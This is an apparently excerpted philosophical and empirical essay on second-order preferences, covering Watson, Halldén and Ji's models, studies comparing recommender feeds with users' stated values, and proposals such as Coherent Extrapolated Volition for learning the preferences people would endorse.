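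What a person concludes on reflection depends on the conditions under which she reflects. A desire can temporarily distort her judgment. In Watson's account, she may think its object worth pursuing only while she has the desire, and in a cooler moment regret having been influenced. He therefore suggests identifying her values with the principles and ends she would put forward in a cool moment without deceiving herself. But calm is not sufficient, because she may still find attitudes she absorbed in childhood convincing when she is calm.

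One could require that the winning preference be formed with fuller information, without pressure or after more time to think. But as *Recognising the importance of preference change* points out, such requirements are themselves preferences about preferences. A woman who trusts her first reactions to people more than her later reasoning about them might reject a test that always favors the preference she would have after long deliberation. Telling her that she would accept the test after enough deliberation assumes that deliberation has the authority she disputes.

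Watson argues that a person can reject one set of ends and principles only from the standpoint of another set that she accepts, so she has to take some of her values for granted whenever she reflects on her preferences. He also allows that she may have more than one standpoint and that some of her conflicts may have no resolution. She might then endorse a preference from one standpoint and reject it from another, and asking which preference she endorses would not determine which one she should follow.

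## Changing preferences and learning which ones people endorse

How much a treatment for the smoker's taste is worth also depends on how likely he already is to prefer abstaining (G). In the earlier example he puts that probability at 0.1, so his expected utility, the average of des F (4.33) and des G (8) weighted by their probabilities, is

0.9 × 4.33 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.70

Suppose a treatment would raise the probability of G to 0.5. His expected utility would then be

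0.5 × 4.33 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.17

He should therefore accept the treatment if its price and discomfort come to less than 1.47 units.

This assumes that the treatment changes the probability of G and nothing else. In particular, a preference produced by the treatment must be as likely to make him abstain as one acquired in some other way. If the preference from the treatment gave him only an even chance of abstaining, its desirability would be 5 instead of 8, and the treatment would be worth only about 0.27.

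The treatment must also cause the change. Suppose it had no effect, but half the people who enrolled already preferred abstaining. Learning that he would enroll could then raise his probability of G to 0.5, and by Jeffrey's measure enrolling would look as attractive as if the treatment worked. As with Fisher's smoking gene, enrolling would be good news about his existing tastes, but that is no reason to pay for the treatment.

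### Which preferences are worth keeping

In 1980, the philosopher Sören Halldén proposed a general rule for comparing the value of different preferences. Jun Hyun Ji discusses it in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*. In Halldén's thought experiment, a man likes orange juice best, then grape juice, then water, and gasoline least. He needs brain surgery that will take away his ability to tell either water from gasoline or orange juice from grape juice, and the surgeon asks which ability he would like to keep. He would obviously keep the ability to tell water from gasoline, although he likes both juices better than water.

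According to Halldén, a preference is worth keeping in proportion to the difference in utility between the things it distinguishes. Suppose the man gives orange juice a utility of 10, grape juice 9, water 6 and gasoline −100. The difference is 106 between water and gasoline but only 1 between the juices, so his preference for water over gasoline is more worth keeping. Choices between gambles can show which difference is larger. The man would rather toss a coin for water or grape juice, with an average utility of 7.5, than for orange juice or gasoline, with an average of −45. This method of comparing differences in utility comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who used it in 1926.

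The rule leaves out how often a preference affects what someone does. If the man chose between juices every day and almost never came across an unlabeled glass of gasoline, the small difference could add up to more than the large one. The rule also takes his present ranking for granted. Ji objects that Halldén's agent never considers the value of acting against his own preference, so his preferences are already ideal by assumption. Applied to the smoker, the rule would count his preference for smoking as worth keeping just because he ranks smoking higher. The rule helps someone decide which of his preferences would be worst to lose, but not whether he would be better off if one of them were reversed.

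*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* gives a procedure for deciding which of a person's old preferences to keep when a new one conflicts with them, as in the earlier example of law, medicine and teaching. It starts with the new preference and adds back the old comparisons that do not conflict with it. It then considers the rest in order of importance to her, leaving out any that would create a cycle. If two conflicting comparisons matter equally, she gives up both. An observer who sees which comparisons she keeps can therefore infer which ones matter more to her.

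### What choices reveal

That inference works because the observer sees her rankings before and after a conflict. Usually an observer sees only what someone picks from the options available. Ji's 2025 model shows why this is often not enough. In it, the value of choosing an option x from a menu A is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v(x) is the value of the chosen option according to the ranking the person thinks she ought to have. A reluctant smoker might give abstaining an ideal value of 10 and smoking 0, whatever he actually does. r(A) is a reference option, which may be a gamble between the options on the menu A, and v(r(A)) is its ideal value. The difference between v(x) and v(r(A)), written V(x, A), measures how well the choice compares with the reference. Ji interprets a positive difference as pride and a negative one as something like guilt or disappointment. If the menu has only one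 option, that option is its own reference and V is zero, since taking the only thing available expresses no preference.

The reference point depends on the person's attitude to freedom of choice. If the smoker judges himself against the best option, abstaining is worth 0 and smoking −10. He can only lose by having a choice, so he would rather have no cigarettes in the house. Ji calls this attitude "paternalistic". If he judges himself against the worst option, abstaining is worth 10 and smoking 0, and he would rather have cigarettes within reach so that he can turn them down. Ji calls this "libertarian".

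In a more realistic version, the reference depends on temptation. Let u measure how tempting each option is. The ideal value of the reference is then the highest total of v and u on the menu, minus the highest u. If smoking has a temptation of 4 and abstaining 0, the reference is worth 10 − 4, or 6, so abstaining is worth 4 and smoking −6. If smoking's temptation rises to 15, the reference is worth 15 − 15, or 0, and abstaining is worth 10. Without temptation, abstaining would be worth nothing, because it would be no achievement. For the same reason, preferring water to gasoline earns no credit in this version. Halldén's patient is asking what he would lose along with a preference, whereas Ji's model measures how much credit someone deserves for a choice.

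The model's central lesson is that if the menu never changes, ranking the options by V gives the same order as ranking them by v, because v(r(A)) is the same number whichever option the person chooses. A man who turns down cigarettes because he is proud to do so behaves just like a man who simply prefers not to smoke. Ji points out that Jeffrey's smoker only ever chooses between smoking and abstaining. His choices therefore cannot show whether he has a second-order preference.

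Changing the menu of options could reveal more. Ji considers a "dictator game", an experiment in which one person, the dictator, divides money between himself and a passive recipient. The dictator expects to be selfish but would like to be generous. He can split $10 equally, or keep $6 and leave the recipient $4. If he chooses the equal split, he can be proud of having given up a dollar. If a third option gave each of them $7, he would take it, but it involves no sacrifice and so gives him no reason for pride. A dictator who cares enough about that pride might prefer the smaller menu, even though it leaves both people poorer. But Ji notes that a dictator who removes the $7 option himself may feel responsible for the money they both lose, which could spoil the pride he was hoping for.

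Ji therefore proposes a test in which the recipient chooses the dictator. The recipient sees which options several candidates had in earlier games and what each chose. He also knows that his own dictator will have to choose between the equal and the selfish split. He should prefer a candidate who chose the equal split when the selfish one was available, and avoid a candidate who did the opposite. Candidates who had only one option, whether equal or selfish, should fall in between because they revealed nothing about their preferences. A candidate who took an option that was better for both players should also fall in between.

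This would be a clean way to observe a preference about someone else's preferences. But the recipient cares about the dictator's preferences only because they affect how much money he gets, and anyone who draws sensible conclusions from past behavior would rank the candidates the same way. The predicted result would therefore not show that people have preferences about their own preferences. Offering smokers treatment would come closer to testing that, although some might accept only because they wanted to stop smoking and did not care whether they still enjoyed it.

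### What people choose and what they say they want

Recommender systems, which select posts and videos for each user, learn mainly from behavior. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that they therefore cannot track second-order preferences. He takes up Sen's argument from the 1970s that an observer who sees someone light a cigarette cannot tell from that alone whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed. Similarly, a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds may want more like it, may find it eye-catching but a waste of time, or may have been talking to someone instead of watching. A system that records only the twelve seconds will treat all these cases alike.

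However, Brown also describes an experiment in which people's choices revealed more because they had different options. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. 78% set binding limits without being paid to and were still using them in the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. This is good evidence that many of them wanted to use their phones less than they otherwise would have. It is weaker evidence of a second-order preference, since a person can want to limit her phone use without caring whether she still has the urge.

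In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared people's behavior with what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X. For each user, they collected the ten posts that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest, largely by predicting what the user would engage with, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then asked users whether they wanted to be shown posts like each of these.

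Users rated the posts the algorithm selected slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), but they rated the political posts it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts people said they wanted.

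Milli and colleagues also ranked the roughly twenty posts by each user's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because they contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the opponents stayed about the same. People's stated preferences can thus include biases they don't want to lose.

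The study measured stated first-order preferences, since the question was about which posts people wanted to see. A user might answer no because she dislikes a post, or because she knows she would read it eagerly and wishes she wouldn't. Only the second reason involves a preference about her own preferences, and the survey did not distinguish between the two reasons.

Asking people about their values comes somewhat closer, at least if valuing something means desiring to desire it, as Lewis held. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about values such as tradition and caring for others, and compared their answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their stated values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts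 that the algorithm promoted were slightly negatively correlated with them (−0.15).

Some kinds of behavior also matched people's values better than others. The correlation for reposts was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans, but for replies it was −0.07 and 0.06. People may often reply to posts because they object to them. These figures are less certain than the main result because they come from only 149 participants who engaged with posts in the day after the researchers collected their feeds. Even someone who values caring for others may have no view about whether she should enjoy an argument online.

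Choices can also be more informative than statements. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. An AI system given only a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of that person's choices in 13 new pairs, while one given only the written instructions predicted 71%. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The written instructions did worse largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words, since instructions written by an AI system did about as well as the choices. People were also little better than chance at picking which of the two systems would predict their choices more accurately.

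This experiment was also about first-order preferences. Its standard of success was what people later chose, which made sense for lotteries but would be misleading for a habit they regretted. A system could score 100% by predicting every cigarette a smoker lit, without detecting that he wished he didn't want to smoke.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested a way to ask people directly about the preferences a system attributes to them. A model described in ordinary language what it had inferred from each choice, such as that someone likes emotionally rich films, and people could then confirm or correct the description. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, these corrections further improved the model's predictions. Participants also "endorsed" the results, meaning that they judged them accurate. A reluctant smoker and a contented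 one would both endorse, in this sense, the statement that they like cigarettes. To measure second-order preferences, researchers would need to ask another question, such as whether the person wants to have the preference or wants the system to act on it.

### Preferences people would have under better conditions

A system could try to estimate people's idealized preferences, the ones they would have with more information or time to reflect, instead of relying on what they now choose or say. But choosing those conditions already relies on preferences about preferences, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* argues. Discounting choices made in anger, for example, assumes that calm preferences deserve more weight, and some users may reject that assumption.

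A system would still need such assumptions even if it watched people for longer. The paper cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot determine both what someone prefers and how rational they are. A man who smokes may prefer smoking and be acting rationally, or he may prefer abstaining and be failing to act on that preference. Both explanations fit his behavior however long the system watches him, so it needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake to choose between them.

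One way to judge a change in preferences is to wait and see whether people approve of the result. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement in roughly this way, measuring how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole course of events, including changes in her preferences, when she looks back on it with the preferences she has at the end. This could identify a feed that people enjoyed at the time but later regretted. But if this were the only test, a treatment that made the reluctant smoker love tobacco and forget his objections would pass, since he would look back on it with pleasure. The earlier calculation avoids this problem by using his present utilities, but it leaves out anything he might learn from the change.

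People also care how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* calls these attitudes "preference-change preferences". A smoker might welcome a new taste he acquired through practice or argument, but object to the same taste if an advertisement had produced it without his noticing. Knowing only that he approves of his final preference would not tell us how he acquired it.

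In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky includes second-order wants in the goal he proposes for a very powerful AI. He writes, "We may want things we don't want to want." The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes can be predicted and broadly agree.

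Yudkowsky illustrates this with Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people, but in fact hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred would not include helping him kill Steve.

The proposal also considers what people want the extrapolation to include. Before working out what Fred would want, the system would check whether he wants a given desire to count. This partly answers the argument that idealized preferences depend on preferences about preferences, because people's own second-order preferences would help set the conditions. But someone still has to decide how the process begins, including how much weight it gives to Fred's wish to be different. A person who distrusts long deliberation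 might object before the process had gone far enough to consider her objection.

Yudkowsky is cautious about extrapolating too far. He thinks people should not claim to act on a friend's behalf once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. For an AI, he suggests that predictions about very distant versions of ourselves should weigh more heavily against an action than for one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, reserves the proposal for an extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals.

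Another danger is that a person may aspire to a harmful ideal. Stanovich warns that nothing in Frankfurt's account protects higher-order judgments from damaging ideas that people pick up from others. A woman who joins a cult might come to wish she cared less about her family. A system that made her more like the person she wished to be would weaken one of her better attachments. More knowledge would help if her wish depended on a false belief about her family, but might not if she had simply come to admire detachment.

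Stanovich therefore doubts that any level of preference should serve as a fixed foundation. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. A smoker can criticize his taste for tobacco because he wants to be healthy, and later criticize an excessive concern with health because he enjoys life. This method may fail, since the preference he relies on to criticize another may itself be mistaken.
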